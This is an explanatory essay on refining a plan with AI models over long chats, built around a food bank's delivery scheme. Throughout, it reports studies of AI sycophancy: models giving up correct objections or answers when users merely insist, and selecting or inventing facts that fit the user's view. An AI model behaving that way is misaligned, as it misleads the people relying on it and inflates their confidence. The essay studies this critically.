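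A more specific check did better. Jin and colleagues had the model identify a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, and then examine that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones. The equivalent for the food bank would be to ask a new chat how long a route with 14 stops takes, without revealing that the plan allows an hour. The percentages don't carry over to delivery rotas, because the study used medical images and models much weaker than leading assistants.

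### Asking a different model

If a model repeats its mistakes in a fresh conversation, the coordinator could ask another company's model to do the review. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems in logic, mathematics and general knowledge. They measured how much more often a model's answers are right when a checking model has accepted them. If 60% of all the answers are right, and 75% of those the checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

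Song's follow-up is closer to reviewing a document. A single review by GPT-5.4 scored an F1 of 32.3%, not significantly higher than the 28.6% for Claude in a fresh session. But the two models found partly different errors. One review from each found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). If the two models' detections had been independent, one review from each would have found about 64% of the errors.

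Part of the advantage may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from using a different model. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. These figures also come from the first run, which was Claude's best. Over all the runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher than Claude did when reviewing Claude's work, so a different model is not necessarily worth using.

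A second model can also raise false alarms because of gaps in its own knowledge. Song estimated that such gaps caused 9.4% of the other models' false alarms. Most often, the model claimed that a real tool or feature did not exist. The coordinator should check such a claim before changing the plan.

### How far models' mistakes coincide

Different companies' models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. The errors of the two best assistants available may therefore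 be less independent than those of two mediocre ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. The formula uses the number of judges, k, and the average correlation between their errors, r:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation between them was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Pairs from different families were almost as correlated as pairs from the same family.

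Using a less similar model may help less than using a more accurate one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two reviewers both accept a false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

joint acceptance = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

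Suppose each reviewer accepts 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each reviewer accepts only 10% of false claims, both accept 4.2%.

The two correlations in this example are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues found within and across model families. They come from one method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With that method, joint acceptance fell from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. With another method, it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models judged short factual claims, not plans, but the formula applies to any pair of reviewers.

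Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%), so choosing among their answers could not have produced a correct one for those problems. The figure is dated because newer models are much better at mathematics, and nobody can calculate the equivalent figure for plans.

### Asking a person

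People seem to make more varied mistakes than models do. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of question. This comparison is rough because Kohli treated the annotators as interchangeable and took the view of a majority of annotators as the right answer, which probably favours people. In the peer reviews discussed earlier, two human reviewers also shared far fewer of their criticisms than two AI reviewers did. Neither of Song's experiments included human reviewers, so they don't show whether an expert would have found more of the planted errors.

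The food bank would consult a person mainly for what that person knows. An insurance broker knows the terms of volunteers' policies, and someone who works at the queue knows which clients struggle to answer the door. A second model has no more access to this knowledge than the first. A person with no relevant experience may add little, and a friend of the coordinator may be reluctant to criticise the plan. Experts' time is scarce, so it makes sense to use a new chat and a second model first to remove contradictions and arithmetical mistakes, and save the expert for questions that depend on local knowledge.

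No matter who reviews the plan, the coordinator should collect all the objections before answering any. A new chat soon stops being fresh if the coordinator defends the plan in it.

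## How objections are softened, dropped or outdated as a conversation grows

The coordinator spends much of a refinement session defending the plan. By turn 40 all 12 objections have some kind of answer, but some of those answers may be worthless. One early objection, that clients without phones cannot book, could end in at least four ways.

### Four fates of one objection

The user and assistant might answer the objection on its merits. A volunteer goes through the client list and finds 11 people without a phone. Nine have a support worker who agrees to book for them, and version 4 of the plan gives the other two a standing delivery every Thursday. The check could have counted against the plan if, for instance, most of the 11 had nobody to book for them.

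The user and the assistant might instead reword the plan so that the objection no longer applies. Version 4 now reads "every registered client can book", but the registration form requires a phone number. The claim is true only because the same 11 people can't register, and they still have no way to get food.

Or the assistant might drop its objection. The coordinator replies that everyone has a phone. The assistant repeats its concern, the coordinator says with some irritation that this won't be a problem, and the assistant agrees and never mentions it again.

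An objection can also weaken before it disappears. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models respond to users' factual errors, distinguishes explicit pushback, such as "that is false", from indirect pushback, such as "needs a minor adjustment". By turn 20, "11 clients cannot book" may have become "some clients may benefit from extra support with booking", which a trustee could read without noticing a problem.

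Finally, a good answer to an objection can go out of date. The arrangement in version 4 works until version 15, when the coordinator worries that drivers will find nobody at home and adds a text message that clients must answer on the morning of each delivery. Support workers can still book, but the 11 clients can't answer the text. The objection was answered in version 4, so nobody raises it again.

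The coordinator could list the objection as resolved in every one of these cases.

### Monster-barring and exception-barring

Mathematicians have long experience of defining problems away. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) imagines a class discussing Leonhard Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The formula is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube, for example, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. After the teacher presents a proof, a student describes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which V − E + F is 4.

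Another student, Delta, replies that the hollow cube is "a monster" and not a polyhedron, because a polyhedron is a single surface and the hollow cube has two. A classmate then joins two triangular pyramids along an edge. The result is a single surface with a total of 3, so Delta adds another condition to the definition. Somebody suggests settling the matter permanently by defining a polyhedron as anything that obeys the formula. Lakatos calls Delta's method monster-barring and complains that the redefinition is "always ad hoc". The method can exclude any counterexample, so its success is not evidence for the formula.

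The registration form is monster-barring because it changes who counts as a client and leaves the booking system as it was. A trustee can detect this by asking what has changed for the people the objection was about.

Exception-barring is more honest. A student called Beta accepts that the hollow cube is a polyhedron, admits that the formula fails for it, and restricts the claim to polyhedra without cavities. Beta then has to exclude tunnels because of a solid shaped like a picture frame, and has to add another exclusion for the joined pyramids. The teacher asks how Beta can be sure of having listed all the exceptions. In the history behind the dialogue, Lhuilier published a list of exceptions in 1812–13 that seemed to his editor to be the only ones possible, but Hessel noticed the joined pyramids twenty years later.

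Beta then retreats to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. Lakatos calls this strategic withdrawal, and the teacher points out that it may exclude many solids that obey the formula without guaranteeing that the remaining ones do.

The food bank could reasonably limit delivery to clients who can book and keep the hall open on Tuesdays for everyone else. The trustees can see that restriction and work out what it would cost. But if the plan goes on to exclude clients without a fixed address, then clients who are out in the mornings, each exclusion answers only the latest objection, and the next objection will probably require another exclusion. The coordinator could avoid nearly all objections by delivering only to people who have booked successfully before, but that scheme could no longer replace the queue.

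A real repair changes the part that failed. One step of the teacher's proof removes triangles from a flat network one at a time. When a student shows that this doesn't work for every triangle, the teacher limits the step to triangles on the boundary. That version fails too, and the teacher openly proposes a third. The teacher could have claimed to mean a special kind of boundary triangle all along, but refuses to make "surreptitious changes" with sentences that begin "I meant". A coordinator who once promised deliveries to everyone, and now means everyone with a phone, should also say openly that the promise has changed.

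### Giving way to a user who insists

An assistant should drop an objection when the coordinator gives it a good reason. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, therefore counts a failure only when a model abandons its position because the user insists, escalates or shows distress without adding anything relevant to the question. In one example, a user worries that a message will make someone called Dave feel targeted. The model criticises the draft twice. When the user then demands a yes or no, the model calls the message fair, tells the user to send it and takes back its criticism.

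Human reviewers also change their minds sometimes. At the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024 and 2025, 17–23% of reviewers' scores rose after the authors replied and 75–81% stayed the same, according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026). *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) associates vague or evasive replies with unchanged scores and clarifications backed by evidence with higher ones, although replies that simply agreed or disagreed could also help. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI referees yielded to confident rebuttals that contained no evidence.

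The largest of these experiments, reported in *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026), included 1.2 million trials with 500 health questions and five models that anyone can download. In some trials, the user's first message contained both the question and a false claim. In others, the model answered first, and the user challenged correct answers with the false claim. The models adopted the claim in 2.53% of the first kind of trial and gave up their correct answer in 6.99% of the second. Four of the five models followed this pattern, while GPT-OSS-120B gave in less than 1% of the time in both.

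When the user cited several invented sources in a single message, models gave way 3.08% of the time, up from 1.99% when the user cited nothing. The same sources lowered the rate from 8.69% to 5.67% when the user cited them after the model had already answered. Ping and colleagues found that, in the written reasoning of two of the models, 24.1% of sentences assessed the user's claim when the fake source came as a later challenge, compared with 18.2% when it came in a single message. They suggest that a separate turn gives the model a chance to examine the source. However, a single fake source made Qwen2.5-72B more likely to give way in the second turn.

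The finding is uncomfortable for the food bank because "That won't be a problem" is a bare assertion, the kind of pushback that worked best on average once the model had answered. Rates below 10% offer limited reassurance, since each user in the study pushed back only once and the questions had verified answers. An assistant has much less evidence to support its objection when the question is whether a particular client can find somebody to book for them.

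Models almost always kept their answer when little of their reasoning revisited it, and abandoned it about 77% of the time when more than 40% of their reasoning did. This is only a correlation, and a model may revisit its answer because it was already likely to change it. Still, asking a specific question, such as "how many clients on this list have no phone?", seems better than asking "are you sure?"

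Challenging an answer may not be the more effective kind of pressure. Ping and colleagues note that SycEval, an earlier study that drew on the same collection of medical questions, found more sycophancy when the false claim came in the first message. Researchers can also overcount how often models abandon their answers. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), small models often seemed to abandon an answer when they were rejecting something in the challenge. For example, a model might respond to the claim that its friends disagreed by saying that it had no friends. Such replies made up between 50% and 99% of the apparent abandonments, depending on the model.

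In the medical study, the models gave up correct answers, and an assistant can give up a sound plan in the same way. If a trustee joins the chat at turn 30 and wrongly says that support workers may not book for clients, the assistant may scrap an arrangement that works. Claims of expertise add to this risk. When the user claimed to be a physician, the odds that a model would give up a correct answer were 2.62 times as high as for a layperson.

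### Confidence after a challenge

Asking the assistant how confident it is may not help the coordinator spot a weak concession. The study of trivia questions by Zhang, Li and colleagues, which found that Llama 3.1 8B became overconfident after a persuasive message, also had the model put its confidence into words. The average gap between this stated confidence and accuracy was 22 percentage points before the message and 42 afterwards. A rise in confidence didn't reliably mean a better answer either. Across three sets of questions, the model had moved from a right answer to a wrong one in 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence rose.

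The effect was smaller for Gemma 2 9B, whose gap in stated confidence on the same trivia questions grew from 26 to 31 points. All the models in the study were small, so the figures are a poor guide to leading assistants.

Zhang, Li and colleagues reduced the problem by training a small separate network to estimate confidence from the model's internal activity. For Llama on the trivia questions, this cut the gap after the persuasive message to 2.3 points. But the coordinator lacks the two things this method needs, which are access to the model's internals and thousands of questions with known answers.

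### What a long history does to a model's judgement

The assistant may become more agreeable even if the coordinator never argues. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. Each student had one continuous conversation, with an average of 90 queries. The researchers then gave these histories to five models and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from online posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user had done something wrong.

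They compared this with giving the model no history, and with giving it a memory profile (a short summary of the user distilled from the conversation) and an instruction to personalise its answer. The table gives the share of sycophantic answers without a history and the estimated change, in percentage points, with each kind of context.

| Model | No history | With the conversation | With a memory profile |
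|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

The conversation itself had little effect on how sycophantic Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini were, and GPT 5.1 stayed steady. Length alone can also increase sycophancy. Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9 points, after being given unrelated conversations that revealed nothing about the user. Another model judged the answers, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 81.5% of the answers the annotators checked.

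Memory profiles can bias a fresh-session review. Many assistants save facts about a user and load them into new chats, so the coordinator's new chat may contain a note that they are proud of the delivery scheme. Turning memory off is a sensible precaution. A note can also make a model too critical. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.7 judging a sound business argument. Without a memory, the model did not assert a particular flaw in any of ten attempts, and it praised the same move as wise. With a saved note that the user wanted brutal criticism, it asserted the flaw every time. An assistant that remembers such a request could reject a good answer about the 11 clients.

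Argument in a conversation changes models' stated positions more than information does. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, gave them a task, and asked again. GPT-5 changed its position in 54.7% of cases after debating moral dilemmas and safety with another model, and in 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it over ten rounds. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rates were 24.9% and 27.2%. Reading long political texts changed between 7% and 27% of positions, depending on the model. After researching political topics themselves, models changed no more than 11% of their positions, and GPT-5 changed 1.7%.

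Geng and colleagues also measured behaviour through the actions a model chose, such as booking a vegan restaurant. In their closer analysis of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the models' stated positions shifted within the first few rounds of persuasion, while their actions kept shifting as the conversation grew from two rounds to ten. The assistant at the food bank might similarly give up an objection at turn 5 but only gradually stop allowing for it in its plans.

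A changed position is not necessarily worse. The moral dilemmas had no agreed answer, and the researchers chose topics on which models often disagree. But by turn 40, most of what the assistant has read consists of arguments for one plan, some of them from a coordinator whose position may also be changing.

### Noticing a limit and planning past it

In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a refinement session. They wrote 490 scenarios on topics such as travel, household planning and business decisions. In each, a simulated user revealed the facts a little at a time while reacting to what the model wrote. They graded only the final answer, using fixed rules for what it must and must not contain in each scenario.

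In one scenario, a beginner wants an Excel spreadsheet to track stock. Over the conversation, the user adds barcode scanning, links to a payment system, live updates across several sites and demand forecasts, then asks for a timeline to build it all within a couple of months. By now this is a project for a large company, and a good answer would reject the timeline. The model in the example recognised how complicated the system had become but still wrote a month-by-month plan.

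The nine models passed 87–96% of the memory scenarios, which tested whether they could keep track of details. They did much worse on scope creep, in which requests grow beyond what the user can manage. The average pass rate there was 25%, ranging from 10% for Qwen3.6-27B to 44% for Kimi K3. Goal shift was equally hard. In those scenarios, the user moves on to practical details before settling a basic decision, and the model has to return to the decision when the facts rule out going ahead. The model listed as OAI-5.5 passed 96% of the memory scenarios but only 12% of the goal shift ones. The food bank's session would fail in the same way if the assistant never came back to whether clients want deliveries.

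The researchers took scenarios that a model had consistently failed and put all the user's facts and the final request into one message. A substantial share of the failures became passes, so difficulty alone does not explain them. Scenarios that models had already passed were mostly unaffected. In scope-creep conversations, models often identified a capacity limit at first, then accommodated one request after another until they produced a plan that ignored it. When they received all the information in one message, they were more likely to object or suggest something feasible.

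In a further experiment, swapping the earlier turns between models that had passed a scenario and models that had failed it changed most results. When failing models received the whole earlier conversation of a model that had passed, 62.5% of failures became passes. The opposite swap turned 60.4% of passes into failures. When models received one of their own earlier conversations instead, they got the same result every time.

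Suppose the food bank has six drivers, and at turn 12 the assistant warns that they can serve about 60 households. The coordinator then adds evening slots, a second neighbourhood and hot meals, and each request seems small. At turn 35 the assistant may produce a tidy rota for 110 households, although the coordinator never refuted or even mentioned the warning.

Simple reminders did not solve this. Chen, Li and colleagues tried prompting models to track the facts, adding visible summaries of those facts, and letting models correct their answers. Some models gained a few points from one of these methods, but no method raised the overall pass rate by more than 0.6%. The pass rates are weak evidence about everyday use, because the researchers designed the scenarios as a stress test with simulated users. People who checked 100 of the scenarios judged 87 sound in every respect.

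### Answers that a later version undoes

The text message in version 15 poses a different difficulty, because the assistant has to follow the new requirement and also notice how it affects an old answer. TurnFlow includes scenarios in which constraints from separate turns conflict, and the nine models passed 57% of them on average.

Models can also mishandle the change itself. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) revealed 414 tasks involving mathematics, code, databases and software tools over several turns each. Every task had one version in which the user proposed a change and then accepted it, and another in which the user rejected the same change. For example, a customer buying four bags asks about buying two, then either switches to two or stays with four.

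Across eight models, accuracy was 55.4% when nobody proposed a change, 49.9% after an accepted change and 47.4% after a rejected one, although a rejected change should have made no difference. Of the new errors after a rejection, 60% contained the rejected content. Of those after an acceptance, 31% contained the requirement that the change had replaced. The models seemed to treat whatever the user had mentioned as still in force.

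Part of the loss came from the longer conversation itself. When the user asked two clarifying questions and changed nothing, accuracy fell to 51.0%, so an accepted change lowered it by only about one point more. Rejected changes lowered accuracy further as they accumulated. In tests of four models, four rounds of proposing and rejecting changes lowered accuracy by 20.8 points, compared with 8.1 for four rounds of clarification. A refinement session contains many rejected ideas, and a proposal that the coordinator turned down at turn 9 could reappear in version 19.

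GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4 kept at least 85% accuracy on the programming tasks whether the user clarified, accepted or rejected. Both did much worse on the other kinds of task, so a coordinator can't assume that an assistant that handles revisions to a program will handle revisions to a plan. The tasks were also easier than the food bank's in one respect, because each change affected a single requirement and the user stated it plainly. At the food bank, nobody told the assistant that a text message in version 15 was related to phones in version 4.

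In a passage quoted in the blog post *lakatos as dialectical realist* (2009), Lakatos says that after mathematicians refute and improve a conjecture, one of their steps is to check the consequences they had already accepted from the old version. The equivalent for a plan is to revisit answered objections after a revision, and the coordinator will need a rule for deciding which ones to reopen.

The experiments suggest an easy way to do this check. Models did far better when they had the whole task in one message. In the study of changed minds, accuracy on the unchanged tasks was 91.7% in a single message and 55.4% over several turns. The coordinator could therefore paste version 19 into a new chat, together with the 12 objections and the answer given to each, and ask which answers no longer hold. No study here tested this on plans, but a model given "clients must reply to a text" and "11 clients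 have no phone" in the same message has a good chance of spotting the problem. The search for new objections is a separate job and needs its own chat.

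## Why users become more confident

By turn 40 the coordinator is much surer of the plan than at turn 1. This is partly justified, because the plan has improved. But their confidence has also grown with every reassuring reply, including replies that contained no information about whether the plan would work. This can happen to users who are neither vain nor careless.

### Examples chosen to fit a belief

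*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes a user who reasons perfectly except that they treat the assistant's examples as independent evidence about the world, when the assistant has chosen them to fit what the user just said.

Suppose a coordinator thinks there is a 70% chance that clients want deliveries and a 30% chance that they would rather queue. The coordinator states one of these views, and the assistant replies with a story from another food bank. If clients want deliveries, 80% of such stories are happy, compared with 20% if they would rather queue. The assistant picks a story as if the stated view were correct, whether or not it is.

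In the model, a user who is 70% sure of a view states it 70% of the time. Out of 100 such coordinators, 70 say that clients want deliveries, and 56 of them hear a happy story. The other 30 say that clients would rather queue, and 6 of them hear a happy story. The 62 who hear a happy story become 90% sure that clients want deliveries (56/62), while the 38 who hear an unhappy one drop to 37% (14/38). Everyone's confidence has changed, but the average is still 70%.

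As the conversations continue, each coordinator gradually becomes more certain. About 70 end up convinced that clients want deliveries and about 30 that they don't, and the split would be the same even in a town where every client hated the idea.

The general proof is short. Let d₀ be the evidence the user starts with, h any hypothesis, h* the hypothesis the user states, and d₁ the example the assistant gives. The user applies Bayes' theorem:

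p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) / Σₕ′ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀)

The denominator is the probability of seeing d₁, according to the user's current beliefs. The assistant draws d₁ from p(d₁ | h*), and the user drew h* from p(h* | d₀), so the actual probability of d₁ is Σₕ* p(d₁ | h*) p(h* | d₀). This is the same sum. Averaging over all possible examples means multiplying by that probability, which cancels the denominator:

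average belief in h = Σ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀), summed over d₁ = p(h | d₀)

The average belief after the conversation is therefore the belief the users started with, regardless of the true state of the world. An impartial assistant would draw its examples from the world instead, and the users would gradually settle on the hypothesis that fits the world best.

In the model, a user's opinion alone decides which examples come up. Real assistants are not that bad, because the facts have some influence on what they write.

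### The number game

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction with Wason's number puzzle, this time with people making the guesses and GPT-5.1 supplying the examples. All 557 participants began with the numbers 2, 4 and 6. The hidden rule was that all three numbers must be even, but a natural first guess is narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. They saw a new set of numbers between rounds. The median participant finished the study in 5.4 minutes.

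The experimenters varied how the assistant chose the new sets. If someone guessed "up by two", the set 8, 10, 12 would fit the guess and 2, 8, 14 would contradict it, though both obey the true rule.

| The assistant's examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
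| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

A fifth version of the assistant praised participants' thinking but had no instructions about which numbers to show, and 11.8% of its users found the rule.

People who used the default model became slightly more confident and were nearly always wrong. They found the rule far less often than people who saw random sets (p < .001). The evidence that fitting examples are worse than contradicting ones is weaker. People who saw fitting examples found the rule 8.4% of the time, compared with 14.1% for contradicting examples, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .143) and could easily be chance. Users of the default model also did worse than people who saw contradicting examples, but that difference was significant only on a one-sided test (p = .043).

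The effect on confidence is much clearer. Among people who never found the rule, those who saw fitting examples became 10.5 points more confident, and those who saw contradicting ones became 15.8 points less confident. The random group did best at the puzzle and lost the most confidence, which was appropriate because about 70% of its members were still wrong.

Uneven drop-out slightly complicates the comparison, because 16.1% of participants in the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw fitting examples. The people who left may have been the most confused, but even if all of them had failed, the random group's success rate would still have been about 25%.

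The puzzle puts an agreeable assistant at an unusual disadvantage. Its rule made narrow guesses likely, and when a guess is narrower than the true rule, examples that fit the guess can never expose the mistake. A reply about a delivery scheme can include reasons and warnings as well as examples. But the food bank's coordinator might well ask whether other charities have done this and receive three success stories. The equivalent of the random sets would be a list of every food bank in the region that tried deliveries, including those that gave up.

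### An ideal reasoner over 100 rounds

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates the same kind of feedback over 100 rounds, rather than three, between a chatbot and a user who updates beliefs by Bayes' theorem.

The user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states one of the claims, with a probability equal to the user's current confidence in it.
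2. The chatbot receives two new facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the true claim.
3. The chatbot mentions one fact.
4. The user updates on the reply, believing that the chatbot picked a fact at random and reported it truthfully.

An impartial reply is chosen the way the user believes replies are chosen. A sycophantic reply contains whichever fact most supports the claim the user just stated, or an invented one if neither real fact supports it. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies, π, from 0 to 1 and ran 10,000 conversations at each setting. They counted the conversations in which the user ever became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

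This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and in half the conversations when every reply was. A chatbot that invented facts without regard to the user's opinion did less harm at every rate above zero. Falsehoods therefore explain only part of the harm. Sycophancy adds to it because the user's opinion shapes the reply, which then strengthens that opinion.

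### How true facts mislead

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a sycophantic chatbot that could mention only true facts. It misled users less often than one that could make up false ones, but still more often than an impartial one.

Suppose every reply is sycophantic but true. Under the simulation's settings, when the user states the false claim, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.6²) that at least one of the two facts supports it, and the chatbot mentions that one. A user who thinks the facts arrive at random expects such support 40% of the time if the claim is false and 60% if it is true, so the replies look like what a true claim would produce. When the user states the true claim, the chatbot supports it 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²), so the same selection helps users who happen to be right.

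Under these settings, once a user's confidence in the truth falls below about 29%, it tends to keep falling. An undecided user reaches that point after hearing three more misleading facts than accurate ones, which can easily happen by chance early in a conversation, when the user has little other evidence.

At the food bank, the assistant could report that a nearby charity's deliveries are popular, that a supermarket lends out crates and that volunteers like driving. All of this could be true, but the coordinator would still be badly informed if the assistant left out that two other charities had stopped delivering. Checking each statement would not reveal the omission.

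### Why a warning helps only in part

Chandra and colleagues found that warning simulated users about sycophancy reduced its effect but did not always eliminate it. The warned users started with no idea how often the chatbot flattered and estimated the rate from its replies. They became convinced of the false claim much less often than unwarned users. But when the chatbot could invent facts and π, the rate of flattery, was between 0.1 and 0.5, they were still convinced significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot.

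Even a user who has been warned about sycophancy can't always recognize it, because a sycophantic reply and an honest one can be identical. If the chatbot flatters constantly, the user soon notices that it agrees with everything, stops learning from it and stays undecided, which is safe but not very useful. If it flatters occasionally, the user is right to keep giving its replies some weight, but an unlucky run of them can still mislead. Warned users were more vulnerable to selected facts than to invented ones, and the researchers suspect that selection is harder to detect.

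Suspicion did not protect Allan Brooks, the recruiter who believed he had found a world-changing formula. Chandra and colleagues note that transcripts show he came to suspect the chatbot of sycophancy but continued to spiral. Repeated reassurance can strongly affect even a sceptic who treats each reply as weak evidence. Suppose someone gives an idea a one in 1,000 chance of being sound and thinks reassurance is just 1.2 times more likely if it is sound than if it is not. If that person treats 50 reassurances as independent, the odds rise by a factor of 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, and the belief reaches 90%. If the chatbot would have given the same reassurance either way, the belief should have stayed at one in 1,000.

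A commenter on the forum post about supposed scientific breakthroughs described a milder case. They were deep in a project with an AI model when the post appeared, and they recognised the warning signs and felt crushed. But their work was theoretical and the model seemed only to have helped organise the reasoning, so they half decided that the warning applied to other people and carried on with a sense of dread. The post's author argues that people should decide in advance how they will react to a critical verdict, because otherwise it is easy to dismiss one they don't like. The commenter also raised the risk that such warnings discourage people with sensible ideas.

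Neither story shows how often this happens. Brooks's case became known because it was extreme, and people who comment on a post about false breakthroughs are not typical users.

The simulation doesn't show how often this happens either. It is better evidence that the mechanism can work on a careful person than that it usually does. The simulated user learns about the world only through the chatbot and can't phone another food bank to check. The simulation also counts anyone who reaches 99% confidence in the false claim, even if they later recover. As a rough guide to π, Chandra and colleagues cite earlier tests in which models were sycophantic 50–70% of the time, but those tests measured whether models agreed with users on medical and mathematical questions. In the much larger health study by Ping and colleagues, models gave up a correct answer less than 10% of the time.

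### Agreement and certainty in experiments

Experiments with people support part of this account. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), 3,285 people chatted briefly with models, mostly about political issues. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the first of the three experiments had 1,083 participants. Some discussed gun control with a model that validated their views, some with one that questioned them, and some with GPT-4o without special instructions. A control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs.

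Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that a model that researchers had told to agree with users made them about 4 percentage points more certain of their attitudes and moved those attitudes 2.7 points towards the extreme. Both changes were small, and GPT-4o without instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme.

The third experiment separated validation from facts. Some of the agreeing and disagreeing models supplied facts, and others only praised or challenged the user. The extremity of users' attitudes differed between agreeing and disagreeing models only when the models supplied facts. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the simulations, where selected evidence causes the harm. An assistant with a dry, neutral tone could therefore still make the coordinator overconfident if it mentioned only the points in the plan's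 favour.

Rathje and colleagues also found that people saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. A coordinator may similarly trust the assistant that helped write the plan and find a fresh reviewer unreasonable.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments on personal conflicts with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute that online readers had judged to be their fault, and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those who read an endorsement rated themselves 62% more "in the right" in one experiment and 43% more in the other. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model over eight turns, and the difference was 25%.

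The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Something similar could happen at the food bank, where the clients are the other people affected and nobody in the conversation speaks for them.

Participants trusted the reply less when they were told that an AI, rather than a human, had written it, but this made no significant difference to how much the reply swayed them. The reply had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective.

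Both groups received a judgement, and no group went without advice, so how much of the gap between the percentages came from approval raising people's certainty and how much from disapproval lowering it can't be determined from the experiments. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies, but found that people often took them as approval. A coordinator who mentions a doubtful idea and receives a tidy list of next steps could also mistake the list for approval.

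### Conversations that improved judgement

Talking with a model can also correct false beliefs. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) examined why personal conversations with an AI make people less likely to believe conspiracy theories. Of the changes they tested, only telling the AI to persuade without factual evidence and arguments substantially weakened the effect. The conversations seem to work mainly by giving people relevant counterevidence, rather than through the AI's warmth, lack of judgement or apparent neutrality.

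The same kind of conversation can also lead people to believe conspiracy theories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes experiments in which participants named a theory they were unsure about and then talked to a model that argued either for or against it. A conversation's persuasiveness is therefore not evidence that its conclusion is right. The researchers told the model which side to take, whereas in a refinement session the user's plan sets the direction.

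The most important counter-evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), an experiment in which nobody told the model to take a side. It gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes.

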